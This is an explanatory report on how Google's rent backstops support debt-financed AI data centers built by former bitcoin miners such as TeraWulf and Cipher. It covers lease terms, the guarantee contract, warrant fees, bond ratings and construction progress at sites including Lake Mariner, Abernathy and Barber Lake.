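# Google's credit backstops for TeraWulf and other AI data-center developers, 2025–2026

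## How AI data centers are financed and why lenders want a guarantor

On November 4, 2026, the data-center developer TeraWulf disclosed that Google had agreed to support Anthropic's 20-year leases on three buildings in Hawesville, Kentucky (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*). If Anthropic defaults after a lease has begun, Google must either take over the lease or make a payment that reduces the project's debt (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

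Google has given a credit backstop at Hawesville, where it is neither landlord nor tenant. A credit backstop is a promise by a financially strong company to pay, up to agreed limits, if another party fails to meet its obligations. Google has been making such promises for data centers since August 2025, mostly to help small developers borrow far more than their revenue.

An AI data center is a building that houses specialized chips and supplies the power and cooling they need. The industry measures its size by critical IT load, the megawatts available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. TeraWulf puts its costs at about $8.9 million per megawatt for its current New York project and expects $10 million to $12 million in Kentucky, Griffin reported. At those rates, a 100-megawatt building costs roughly $1 billion, excluding the chips, which are bought separately and often financed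 by different lenders.

### The companies involved

TeraWulf, the developer, secures land and power, builds the data center and leases it out. It started in 2021 as a bitcoin miner, and its co-founders, Paul Prager and Nazar Khan, came from the power company Beowulf Energy, according to the Chinese news outlet 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). Data-center leases made up about 83% of sales in the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from bitcoin and other digital assets fell 69.5% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026).

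Fluidstack is a neocloud, a young company that rents out AI computing capacity. Fortune (2025) described it as a U.K.-based startup. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and needs the computing power. At several sites, Fluidstack leases the building from the developer and Anthropic pays Fluidstack, but at Hawesville Anthropic signed the lease itself, as TeraWulf (2026) announced in July. Google, the main subsidiary of Alphabet, designs an AI chip called the TPU (tensor processing unit). It gains business when Anthropic uses more TPUs, which gives it a reason to guarantee the rent.

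Bitcoin mining and leasing data centers to AI companies both depend on large amounts of power. Miners run warehouses of computers around the clock to earn new bitcoins, and electricity is their main running cost, so they looked for sites with big grid connections before AI companies wanted them. Such connections now take years to get. At Muskie, another site TeraWulf plans in Kentucky, the first 500 megawatts should begin to arrive in 2028, Griffin reported. The next 500 depend on a new gas plant that is not due until 2031.

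That is why an old mining site can be worth more to an AI company than a better-located field. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of how investors paid for Anthropic's expansion, a powered site comes with a grid connection, finished grid work, permits, and equipment and builders already lined up. Former heavy-industry sites have the same appeal. The Hawesville campus stands on the site of an aluminum smelter that reportedly drew about 480 megawatts continuously, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*, and the substations are still there. Developers like TeraWulf have scarce powered sites but lack the billion dollars to develop them.

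### From a plot of land to a repaid loan

Suppose a developer controls a site with 100 megawatts of power and has found a tenant. It sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to hold this project's site, building, lease and debts. The developer puts in some of its own money as equity, and the SPV borrows the rest from banks, private-credit funds or bond investors.

The borrowing is project debt. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, says lenders in such deals rely mainly on the project's expected cash flow and much less on the balance sheet of the sponsor, here the developer that owns the SPV. If the project fails, the lenders can take the building but generally not the developer's other sites, unless the developer has made them a separate promise. In return, they get a borrower that is simple to analyze, with one building, one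 main source of income, and no unrelated business whose losses could hurt it.

The tenant usually signs the lease before construction, because few lenders would finance the project without one, but it pays no rent until the commencement date, when the developer delivers the space. Until then, the project spends money without earning any, and the lenders' collateral is an unfinished building.

Once the lease commences, the lenders control where the rent goes, and the developer gets what remains after everyone else is paid. Moody's *CASE STUDY* on WULF Compute, TeraWulf's project company in New York, describes the usual terms. Rent goes into a locked account and is paid out in a fixed order of priority. A reserve account covers debt payments if cash runs short, and the company must repay principal on a schedule and may take on little further debt. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data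 Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* notes that lenders also commonly insist on approving any important change to the project's main contracts. That right matters a great deal when the lease is the main thing they have lent against.

### How much debt the rent can carry

Lenders price this debt partly by its credit rating. Agencies such as Moody's, S&P, Fitch and KBRA grade how likely a borrower is to pay in full and on time. The top rating is AAA, or Aaa at Moody's. Debt rated BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no junk, so a project just above the line can borrow from more investors, and usually at a lower rate, than one just below it.

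One number that agencies and lenders look at is the debt service coverage ratio:

debt service coverage ratio = (rent − operating costs) ÷ (interest + principal due)

A hypothetical data center costs $1 billion. The tenant pays $110 million a year in rent, and the SPV has $10 million of operating costs, which leaves $100 million. Interest and principal come to $80 million a year. The ratio of income after operating costs to debt payments is 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25, so the SPV could lose a fifth of that income and still make its payments.

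Lenders can also run the sum backwards. They decide what ratio they want and what interest rate they will charge, and the rent then determines how much the SPV can borrow. If it repays the debt in 15 equal annual payments, the amount is the yearly payment multiplied by (1 − (1 + r)^−15) ÷ r, where r is the interest rate. The same $100 million gives very different answers depending on how nervous the lenders are:

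| Ratio lenders require | Interest rate | Yearly debt payment | Debt the rent supports | Equity left to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6% | $80 million | $777 million | $223 million |
| 1.25 | 8% | $80 million | $685 million | $315 million |
| 1.60 | 8% | $62.5 million | $535 million | $465 million |

The building and the rent are the same in every row, but the developer has to find $242 million more in the last row than in the first. TeraWulf's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $76 million, so a gap that large could determine whether a developer like it builds at all.

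Real projects can run on thinner margins than the invented example. KBRA gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes from a data-center company, RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, even though the average ratio was only 1.14. A 12% fall in income after costs would eliminate that margin. KBRA accepted this because a parent company guaranteed that construction would finish, the tenant bears the operating costs, and repayment of the notes does not depend on anyone renewing a lease.

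A coverage ratio measures how far a project's income can fall before it no longer covers the debt payments. A building with one tenant rarely loses only a small part of its income, because the tenant either pays or stops paying. If it stops, the ratio falls to zero whether it started at 1.25 or 1.60, and the lenders are left with the reserve account and an empty building. The tenant's credit therefore matters more than almost anything in the financial model.

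### Why a long lease can be weak security

A 20-year lease is safe to lend against if the tenant is reliable. Lenders got used to data centers whose tenants were hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They worried little about whether a tenant like Microsoft would still be paying rent in the ninth year of a lease.

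Some neoclouds sign 15-year leases while their own customers commit for a few years, or even for hours, according to CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns*. If those customers leave or the price of computing drops, the neocloud still owes the same rent and may be unable to pay it. CRE Daily reports that lenders now ask for additional protection before lending, such as an investment-grade guarantee, upfront collateral or a claim on the AI chips.

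Anthropic is a stronger tenant than most neoclouds. Its annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. But its record is too short to show a lender relying on a 20-year lease how it would perform in bad years. Epoch AI says investors have little evidence of how the company would fare through changes in technology, competition or regulation, so they want a higher return for the added uncertainty. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, but *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the investment firm Blackstone has told investors an investment-grade rating may not follow immediately.

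If the tenant defaults, the SPV can sometimes find another, since powered buildings are scarce. But a large AI company is most likely to default when demand for AI computing has fallen short across the industry. Other tenants will then be scarce too, or will offer less, and the lenders would be selling in the same slump.

A guarantor brings in more lenders and makes the debt cheaper, but lending to a young AI company is possible without one. Epoch AI found that investors had provided some financing that relied on Anthropic's payments with no guarantor, though they charged more for it.

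The tenant's own credit and the guarantee behind the rent limit how high a bond can be rated, according to Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026). A guarantee does not automatically make the debt investment grade. The law firm says that deals end up in high yield when the tenant has no rating, or when a hyperscaler's support is missing, is capped or starts only when rent begins. The rating then depends on the project, and bondholders bear the risk that construction goes wrong.

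The credit rating of a Google-backed bond evidently depends on the terms of the support and the rest of the deal, as well as on Google's name. Moody's and Fitch rated TeraWulf's Google-supported bonds of October 2025 at Ba2 and BB, two steps below investment grade, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Six months later, S&P and Fitch gave BBB−, the lowest investment grade, to notes from another former miner, Hut 8, for a Louisiana data center, as The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026) reported. In both deals Google backed the rent owed by Fluidstack, which was the main tenant in the first and the only tenant in the second.

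### What a backstop is, and what it is not

At its simplest, a backstop commits a guarantor to pay the contracted rent if the tenant does not, as White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* explains. Depending on the contract, the guarantor may pay the missed rent and step into the lease, or make a single termination payment that goes toward the project debt.

The invented data center borrowed $685 million at 8%. Suppose its tenant fails after three years. The guarantor could take over the rent of $110 million a year and have a data center to use, or it could pay off the remaining debt of about $603 million. The unpaid rent over the other twelve years totals $1.32 billion. The headline value of a lease is therefore a poor guide to what its guarantor might have to pay, because a guarantee that covers only the debt can be less than half as large.

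A lender provides the $685 million at the start and waits to be repaid with interest. A guarantor also takes on a real risk, but it does not need to have cash ready when the builders need it and may never have to pay.

A backstop also differs from an equity investment, in which a shareholder puts money into a project and shares in its profit or loss. The distinction is less clear where Google has taken warrants, which are rights to buy a developer's shares at a set price, as its fee for a guarantee. Google gains if the shares rise, but the warrants are payment for the guarantee and don't fund construction.

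Google could instead have leased the space itself. From the commencement date, the lenders would have had a hyperscaler as the tenant, and Google would have owed rent whether or not it needed the building. With a backstop, Google becomes the tenant only if the original tenant defaults and Google takes over the lease.

A rent backstop pays out if the tenant defaults, while a guarantee of corporate debt would pay TeraWulf's lenders whenever TeraWulf failed to, whatever the reason, including a budget overrun or a collapse in the bitcoin price. TeraWulf has said that Google's support relates to lease obligations and not to its corporate debt, Particle News reported, but headlines about Google "backing" TeraWulf can blur the difference. The difference has large financial consequences during construction, because no tenant owes rent yet and a rent guarantee has nothing to cover. Investors then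 depend on the developer to finish the project.

A residual value guarantee protects a landlord against a fall in a building's value by the end of a lease. The Next Web's *Google has promised to pay $44bn of rent* attributes the popularity of these guarantees to the short life of AI hardware, about four to six years, which makes tenants want short leases with options to renew. Because landlords then worry about being left with an empty building, the tenant promises to pay the difference if it leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed sum. Meta has done this for some of its data centers. Google's backstops instead protect landlords and lenders if another company fails to pay.

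## Lake Mariner, New York: Google's first guarantee for TeraWulf

Lake Mariner is TeraWulf's campus in Barker, in western New York. In the first half of 2025, all of TeraWulf's $82 million in revenue came from bitcoin and other digital assets (TeraWulf, 2026). On an August 2025 earnings call, managers said they expected the company's first leases to an AI tenant, the Abu Dhabi cloud company Core42, to start earning revenue that quarter (AllMind, *WULF Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). At the end of September, the company still had 245 megawatts of bitcoin mining capacity and 22.5 megawatts of AI capacity (TeraWulf, 2025).

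TeraWulf disclosed its first deal with Google in its *Form 8-K* (2025). According to the attached investor slides, Lake Mariner already had two high-voltage lines and 500 megawatts of available power, with another 250 megawatts awaiting regulatory approval.

### Three leases in less than a week

On August 13, 2025, Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary, signed two ten-year leases with Fluidstack for buildings CB-3 and CB-4. TeraWulf announced them the next day. Google agreed to back $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received warrants in return. Fluidstack also got 30 days in which no one else could lease the next building, CB-5. On August 18, TeraWulf (2025) announced that Fluidstack had leased CB-5 and that Google had added $1.4 billion to its backstop.

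| | August 14 | August 18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | CB-3 and CB-4 | CB-5 | Three |
| Critical IT load | Over 200 MW | 160 MW | Over 360 MW |
| Rent over ten years | $3.7 billion | About $3.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Google's backstop | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Backstop as a share of rent | 49% | 47% | 48% |
| Shares covered by Google's warrants | 41.0 million | 32.5 million | 73.5 million |

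If Fluidstack used every option to extend its leases, the rent would total about $16 billion, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), an announcement by Fluidstack's lawyers. Fluidstack doesn't have to extend the leases, so lenders can count only on the $6.7 billion.

The leases should be very profitable if Fluidstack pays. Fluidstack covers the full cost of its electricity, and TeraWulf expected to keep about 85% of the rent after the site's operating costs. For all three buildings, that is around $565 million a year out of $670 million, according to Quartr's *TeraWulf (WULF) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). TeraWulf's revenue in the first half of 2025 equaled about six weeks of that rent.

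### What happens if Fluidstack stops paying

Google's promise is in a contract with Fluidstack and Akela that the parties call a recognition agreement. TeraWulf published the form it used for CB-3 and CB-4.

A missed payment does not immediately trigger the guarantee. Before Akela can end the lease, it must notify Google, which may then choose to pay but is not required to. Google has 15 days to say it will pay and 30 days from a correct invoice to do so. If Google pays, Fluidstack stays on as the tenant and the lease continues as before.

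The duty begins if the default stands or Fluidstack becomes insolvent. Akela must notify Google at once, and Google has 30 days to check the facts and respond.

TeraWulf wrote in the body of its filing that Google can respond by either paying a termination fee or paying the missed rent and taking over the lease. The contract attached to the filing limits that choice. During the first six years of the lease, Google must take it over unless the equipment installed in the building could draw less than half of an agreed amount of power, in which case it can choose the fee instead. After six years, Google can choose either option. If it doesn't respond within the 30 days, the contract treats it as having chosen the fee, or the takeover if the fee is unavailable.

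Fluidstack's lease on CB-3 began on July 13, 2026, Griffin reported, so the six years end in July 2032, after the project's bonds fall due in 2030. As long as Fluidstack and its customers fill more than half of the building, a default during the life of those bonds would make Google the tenant, but Google would not have to pay bondholders the outstanding debt.

If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google may also postpone its decision while paying any rent that Fluidstack does not. Akela must then pursue Fluidstack for the money, in court if necessary, and give Google what it recovers. The postponement ends if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, Google stops paying, or Google chooses to end it.

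#### If Google takes over the lease

Google pays the overdue rent within 15 days of an invoice and replaces Fluidstack as tenant. From then on, Google owes the rent as it falls due, even if the parties never sign the transfer.

In return, Google gets a data center. Any Fluidstack customer whose contract calls for at least 200 megawatts can stay for up to 12 months on commercially reasonable terms, but Google does not have to keep it for longer. The agreement also contains rules for equipment that Google owns inside the building, so the parties had at least allowed from the start for Google's hardware being there. For a company short of data-center space, taking over a working building at ten-year-old prices might be closer to a purchase than a loss, though it would be a bad purchase if the default came because demand for AI computing had collapsed.

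Google's maximum cost if it takes over the lease is unclear. The termination fee caps its liability only if Google chooses to pay it. After a takeover, Google owes whatever the lease requires, which could be far more than $3.2 billion. It gets a right to end the lease early, but TeraWulf left the terms out of its public filing. The $3.2 billion total would make most sense as a ceiling if leaving early cost Google roughly the termination fee.

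#### If Google pays the termination fee

Akela has 45 days after the decision period to send an invoice, and Google has 15 days to pay it. The lenders could wait about 90 days from the first notice. Google pays directly into an account it has agreed on with the lenders, so TeraWulf cannot spend the money on something else.

Akela sets the fee, up to a maximum that depends on the date. TeraWulf left out this schedule too, so outsiders can't tell how fast the maximum falls. As an illustration, suppose it starts at $3.2 billion and shrinks like the balance on a loan repaid in ten equal annual payments at 7.75% interest. At the end of year six, when Google first gets a free choice, the maximum would be about $1.6 billion. Fluidstack would still owe about $2.7 billion in rent for the last four years, so paying the fee would be cheaper than staying unless Google had a use for the building.

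If Google pays the fee, it receives a stake in Akela equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing the property. At TeraWulf's current cost of about $8.9 million per megawatt, the three buildings cost roughly $3.3 billion. If the same formula applies to all of them, paying the full $3.2 billion would give Google more than 90% of Akela, and paying $1.6 billion would give it nearly half. TeraWulf's shareholders would lose that share of the business, but the business would also have much less debt. Google's loss would be the fee minus the value of its share of the empty buildings.

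#### What falls outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers missed payments and insolvency. If Fluidstack breaks any other term of the lease, Google may choose to take over the lease. Google can also cancel the agreement if Akela has made a seriously harmful misstatement in it and fails to remedy it within ten business days.

Under one clause, changes to the lease do not release Google from its guarantee. TeraWulf agreed to such a change in July 2026, when it committed about $150 million to fitting out Fluidstack's space in exchange for more than $300 million of extra rent, according to *TeraWulf's $940mn Loss Is Mostly an Illusion*. Together with an increase in capacity at CB-4 and CB-5, this should add over $500 million of rent, bringing the total to about $7.2 billion. If Google's support stayed at $3.2 billion, it now equals 44% of the rent, down from 48%.

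### Who pays for construction

Google's support for each building takes effect only when that building's lease commences, so if TeraWulf had run out of money before finishing a building, Google would have owed nothing for it.

TeraWulf therefore had to raise the construction money itself. Two days after the CB-5 announcement, it completed an $850 million sale of convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Completes $850 Million Convertible Notes Offering* (2025). The offering eventually reached $1.0 billion. Investors accepted 1% interest because they could also profit from the shares. In October, TeraWulf's project company, WULF Compute, raised another $3.2 billion, bringing the total to $4.2 billion. The construction budget for the whole project, including the space leased to Core42, is about $3.9 billion, but TeraWulf also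 has to pay interest while it builds.

Until the backstop takes effect, the only protection Google offers the lenders is its warrants, which it pledged as collateral and which they could seize if the project failed. This protection is weak because the warrants are claims on TeraWulf's shares, which would probably be worth very little if TeraWulf had just failed to finish its most important project.

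### The October 2025 bonds

In late September 2025, TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, expected the company to borrow about $3 billion. Rating agencies were still deciding whether to rate the debt BB, near the top of junk, CCC, near the bottom, or somewhere in between, according to Bloomberg's *Google-Linked TeraWulf Seeks $3 Billion Debt for Data Center* (2025). Moody's eventually rated it Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB, both at the high end of that range.

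WULF Compute sold $3.2 billion of senior secured notes at face value, with 7.75% interest and repayment due in 2030, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025). Interest on the full amount is $248 million a year. Bloomberg reported that investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, over three times the amount on offer.

The noteholders have first claim on nearly everything that WULF Compute and its subsidiaries own. Their collateral also includes a designated Fluidstack bank account, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Plans Record $3.2B Notes Offering to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2025). TipRanks' *TeraWulf announces proposed offering of $3.2B senior secured notes* lists Akela, which leases to Fluidstack, and La Lupa Data, which leases to Core42, among the subsidiaries that guarantee the notes. The notes are therefore also supported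 by some rent that Google does not back.

Google's $3.2 billion backstop equals 100% of the project debt, measured by the face value of the notes, but only 48% of the original rent. That fits its purpose, since TeraWulf had described it from the start as support for project debt.

### Why the bonds were still junk

The debt was rated junk even though Google's backstop matched its full amount. Moody's weighed the long leases and Google's support against construction risk, reliance on a few tenants, and TeraWulf's limited experience in the sector.

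The obvious problem in October 2025 was that none of the three Fluidstack buildings was finished, so none of Google's support was in force. Investors were lending $3.2 billion to a bitcoin miner with 22.5 megawatts of AI capacity, hoping it would complete more than fifteen times that much within about 18 months. Google's support was also capped and took effect only when the rent began, two features that Clifford Chance links to high-yield ratings.

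The bonds also come due long before the leases end. Once all three buildings are running, the $565 million left each year after operating costs should cover the $248 million of annual interest 2.3 times, but that ratio excludes principal. If WULF Compute had to repay the $3.2 billion in equal annual payments over the ten years of the leases, it would owe about $472 million a year, including interest, and coverage would drop to 1.2 times.

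It has much less time than that. TeraWulf expects leasing revenue to reach an annual rate of about $700 million by the end of March 2027, Griffin reported. With 85% of that left after costs, WULF Compute would have roughly $595 million a year. Even if it put all of that toward the notes from then on, well over $1.5 billion would remain unpaid in late 2030. It will have to borrow again to repay the rest, at whatever interest rate lenders charge then.

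Google's backstop makes this refinancing easier, because the leases will still have about six years to run and Google will be backing them. But Google has not promised to repay the notes when they fall due. If Fluidstack is paying its rent on time in 2030 but lenders no longer want to finance data centers, the guarantee won't help the noteholders.

### What Google gets for its promise

Google took warrants from TeraWulf as its fee instead of cash. The warrants for the first two buildings cover 41,011,803 shares at $0.01 each. If the CB-5 warrants carry the same price, Google can buy all 73.5 million shares for about $735,000.

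TeraWulf described the first batch as a stake of about 8% and the combined total as 14%. These pro forma figures count shares that do not exist yet. TeraWulf had 392 million shares just before the deal, so 41 million new ones would have made up 9.5% of the enlarged total. The 8% presumably also counts shares that TeraWulf would issue if holders converted their convertible notes. By June 2026 the company had 499 million shares outstanding, so Google's 73.5 million would have been about 13% of the total after exercise.

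The contract protects Google against part of this dilution. Whenever TeraWulf issues shares to holders of certain convertible notes, the number of shares Google can buy goes up in proportion. Google gets no adjustment if TeraWulf sells new shares for cash, as it did in early 2026 when it raised $1.2 billion.

All the warrants for a building become exercisable at once, on the day the building's lease commences or on an agreed latest completion date, whichever comes first. Google can then exercise them until August 13, 2030. After that first day, the contract no longer restricts sales, although the pledge to the lenders can still apply if the building is late. Google has no voting rights until it exercises the warrants. Any warrants left unexercised at the deadline convert automatically if the shares are worth more than a cent each.

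#### How much the warrants are worth

A warrant with an exercise price of one cent is worth almost as much as a share, so each $1 rise in TeraWulf's share price adds about $73.5 million to the value of Google's warrants. At the share prices just before each announcement, the first batch was worth about $225 million (at around $5.50 a share) and the second about $290 million (at around $9 a share).

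TeraWulf records the warrants as a liability, so their later values appear in its accounts. The September figure below is the June liability minus the gain of about $728 million that EconoTimes reported for the third quarter.

| Date | Approximate value of Google's warrants | As a share of the $3.2 billion backstop |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, at signing | $520 million | 16% |
| December 31, 2025 | $845 million | 26% |
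| June 30, 2026 | $1.82 billion | 57% |
| September 30, 2026 | $1.09 billion | 34% |

At the $15.97 share price in William Blair's *TeraWulf Inc Research Initiation*, the warrants would be worth about $1.17 billion, close to the September figure.

The swings have made TeraWulf's accounts hard to read. When its shares rise, the warrants rise in value and the company books a non-cash loss. It lost $940 million in the second quarter of 2026, including $755.7 million from revaluing Google's warrants, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*.

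#### Whether it was a good price

At signing, Google's fee was worth about 16% of the most it expected to pay under the guarantee, or 1.6% a year over a ten-year lease. A $520 million cash fee would have been more than six times TeraWulf's revenue for the previous half year, so TeraWulf could probably afford the guarantee only by paying in shares.

One way to judge the price is by the interest savings needed to recover it. One percentage point on $3.2 billion is $32 million a year, so the guarantee had to cut the interest rate by a little over three points to earn back $520 million over the five-year life of the notes. That seems plausible for a borrower that might otherwise have been rated near CCC. At the September 2026 value, the required cut is almost seven points, which is much less plausible.

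This probably understates the deal's value to TeraWulf, since the guarantee will still be in place when the company refinances in 2030. Without the guarantee, TeraWulf might not have gotten a loan or a lease at all. Its shares nearly doubled within days of the first announcement, so existing shareholders came out ahead even after giving up a large stake in the company.

The warrants serve as Google's insurance premium, but they are worth most if Lake Mariner succeeds, when Google is unlikely to have to pay anything. If Fluidstack defaulted, TeraWulf's shares would probably fall just when Google had to pay. Google can reduce this problem by selling early, building by building. The changes in TeraWulf's warrant liability match the revaluation losses exactly, which suggests that Google had not exercised any of the warrants up to June 2026.

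### How far construction has come

TeraWulf had planned to have about 40 megawatts running at its CB-3 building in the first half of 2026. It delivered the building in early July, a few days late, which brought the first $600 million of Google's support into force.

By TeraWulf's November 2026 earnings call, Fluidstack's equipment was in place and had power in two of CB-4's four data halls, Griffin reported. The building was not yet earning rent, although in August TeraWulf had expected the first hall to do so from late September, according to The Block. The company still expected all 168 megawatts to be online by the end of the year, as it had originally promised.

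CB-5 has slipped further. In August 2025 TeraWulf expected the building to start operating in the second half of 2026, but the company now aims to have its 168 megawatts online by the end of March 2027. Each month of delay postpones both the rent and the guarantee. A delay of a few months is not unusual for a project of this size, and costs have stayed within the original range of $8 million to $10 million per megawatt.

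As of November 2026, $600 million of Google's $3.2 billion guarantee was in force, or 19%. CB-4 should add about $1.2 billion, since the first two backstops total $1.8 billion, and CB-5 should add the remaining $1.4 billion. By the end of September, TeraWulf had already spent about $2.9 billion of investors' money, or three-quarters of the project's $3.9 billion budget.

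## Abernathy and three other sites leased by Fluidstack

After Lake Mariner, Google repeated the arrangement for other owners. By April 2026, Fluidstack had agreed to lease four more American sites, and Google had guaranteed its rent at all of them. Two of the sites belong to Cipher and Hut 8, which both started out mining bitcoin. Fluidstack is both tenant and part owner at the other two.

| | Abernathy, Texas | Barber Lake, Texas | River Bend, Louisiana | Meridian Arc, Indiana |
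|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner at signing | TeraWulf 50.1%, Fluidstack 49.9% | Cipher | Hut 8 | Next Frontier 50.1%, Fluidstack 49.9% |
| Date | October 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 (bond sale) |
| Critical IT load | 168 MW | 168 MW, later about 207 MW | 245 MW | 430 MW |
| Initial lease | 25 years | 10 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| Rent over that lease | $9.5 billion | $3.0 billion, later $3.8 billion | $7.0 billion | Not announced |
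| Google's backstop | $1.3 billion | $1.4 billion, later $1.7 billion | All $7.0 billion, plus other costs | Amount not announced |
| Project debt | $1.3 billion | $1.4 billion at first | $3.25 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Interest rate | 7.25% | 7.125% | 6.192% | 6.25% |
| Debt falls due | 2030 | 2030 | 2042 | 2031 |
| What Google received | No warrants disclosed | Warrants for about 5.4% of Cipher | No warrants | Not announced |

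The three announced backstops come to about $10 billion of rent. Alphabet's backstops for all projects totaled $48.0 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026).

### Abernathy: half the project for the tenant

TeraWulf and Fluidstack announced a joint venture on October 28, 2025, to build a 168-megawatt data center in Abernathy, Texas, north of Lubbock. Fluidstack would lease the data center for 25 years at a total rent of about $9.5 billion, of which Google agreed to back about $1.3 billion. The venture can also build later phases on the same campus.

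The companies did not name the customer that would use the computers. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025) describes the customer as a "global hyperscale AI platform developing frontier-scale foundation models". This could well be Anthropic, but a few other companies also fit that description.

The project company, Flash Compute, borrowed the construction money in December. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025) reported an offer of $1.28 billion in five-year notes. The company ultimately borrowed $1.3 billion at 7.25%, according to Cahill (2025), the law firm that represented the banks selling the notes. TeraWulf had paid 7.75% for its Lake Mariner bonds two months earlier.

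Google's backstop covers 14% of the rent at Abernathy, compared with 48% at Lake Mariner, but Abernathy's lenders are no worse off because both backstops equal the face value of the project debt. Abernathy's percentage is lower mainly because its lease runs for 25 years instead of ten, which adds to the total rent without requiring a larger guarantee to repay the loan.

#### Who put in the money

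Flash Compute's accounts suggest that Fluidstack paid no cash for its 49.9% of the project. TeraWulf's 50.1% cost it about $450 million. At that price, Fluidstack's share would be worth $448.2 million, and Flash Compute lists exactly that amount as an asset called "deferred charges". Subtracting those charges from the owners' recorded contributions of $798.2 million leaves $350 million.

Most likely, Fluidstack received its stake for signing the lease and bringing Google's guarantee, while TeraWulf supplied all the cash. By the end of March 2026, $350 million of TeraWulf's $450 million would have reached Flash Compute.

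If so, TeraWulf secured its Abernathy tenant in a new way, by giving it half the project. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf had kept full ownership of the buildings and given Google warrants worth about $520 million at signing. Per megawatt, the Abernathy stake cost nearly twice as much as the Lake Mariner warrants, although it also secured a lease that runs 15 years longer.

Google seems to have received no new TeraWulf warrants for Abernathy. Its potential stake in TeraWulf was already 14% in August 2025, before the Abernathy deal. *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单* (张, August 2026), a Chinese article based partly on reporting by The Information, gives the same figure.

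#### A project with debt and no rent

At the end of March 2026, Flash Compute had $1.3 billion of debt and still held almost $1.3 billion in cash. It had about $412 million of property and equipment on its books, roughly a quarter of the $1.75 billion that the notes and TeraWulf's investment would provide.

Flash Compute borrowed everything at the start, so it did not have to ask lenders for more halfway through construction. Most of the money was still unspent in the first quarter, when interest on the debt cost $24.5 million and the unspent cash earned $11.9 million, for a net cost of $12.6 million.

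About $226 million of the cash was restricted, so the company could spend it only for agreed purposes. If all of it were available for interest, it would cover about 2.4 years of payments. Until the lease begins, a reserve like this protects the noteholders more than Google does.

#### TeraWulf sells its share

On July 6, 2026, TeraWulf announced that it would sell its 50.1% stake to an investor group led by Fluidstack. The price was about $530 million in cash, $80 million (about 18%) more than TeraWulf had invested, and the building had not yet earned any rent.

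TeraWulf said it preferred projects it owned outright, where it dealt directly with the customer and controlled the campus. Leaving the venture would also simplify its accounts. On the same day, it announced its own lease with Anthropic at Hawesville, where it could use the money.

TeraWulf gave up a lot of future income, though. The rent averages $380 million a year, and interest on the notes is about $94 million. Even after operating costs and some repayment of principal, half of what remained could have been worth far more than $80 million over 25 years. But TeraWulf would have had to wait for that money and risk Fluidstack failing.

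#### What happened to Google's guarantee

TeraWulf did not mention Google's guarantee when it announced the sale. The guarantee probably stayed in place, because it covers Fluidstack's rent, and the sale changed the ownership of the joint venture but not the tenant or the borrower. Fluidstack still owes the rent to the project, and the project still owes $1.3 billion to its noteholders.

The sale makes the guarantee more important. If Fluidstack had failed before the sale, TeraWulf would have had its own money at stake and a reason to finish the building or find another tenant. Fluidstack now leads the project as well as being its tenant. If it failed, other members of the investor group might step in, but the noteholders would have lost the partner with experience of building such sites and would depend even more on Google.

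### Barber Lake: nearly a copy of Lake Mariner

Cipher Mining, now called Cipher Digital, owns Barber Lake, a site near Colorado City in western Texas. In September 2025, five weeks after TeraWulf's third Fluidstack lease, the company announced a ten-year lease to Fluidstack for 168 megawatts of critical IT load there. The computers and their cooling could draw up to 244 megawatts.

Cipher's lease with Fluidstack closely matches the one for TeraWulf's CB-5 building. Each lease brings in about $3 billion over ten years, and Google backed $1.4 billion of each. In return for backing Cipher's lease, Google got warrants for about 24 million Cipher shares, roughly 5.4% of the company, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*.

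For each billion dollars it guaranteed, Google received the right to about 3.9% of Cipher, compared with 4.4% of TeraWulf. The similar percentages suggest that Google used a common formula, although they can't be compared as prices because the two companies had different market values.

Fluidstack later leased the rest of the site. Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining additional 56 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack* puts the additional rent at about $830 million and the additional backstop at $333 million. The 56 megawatts are the expansion's total power supply, which would provide about 39 megawatts of critical IT load if the computers take the same share as before. Davis Polk mentions no further warrants.

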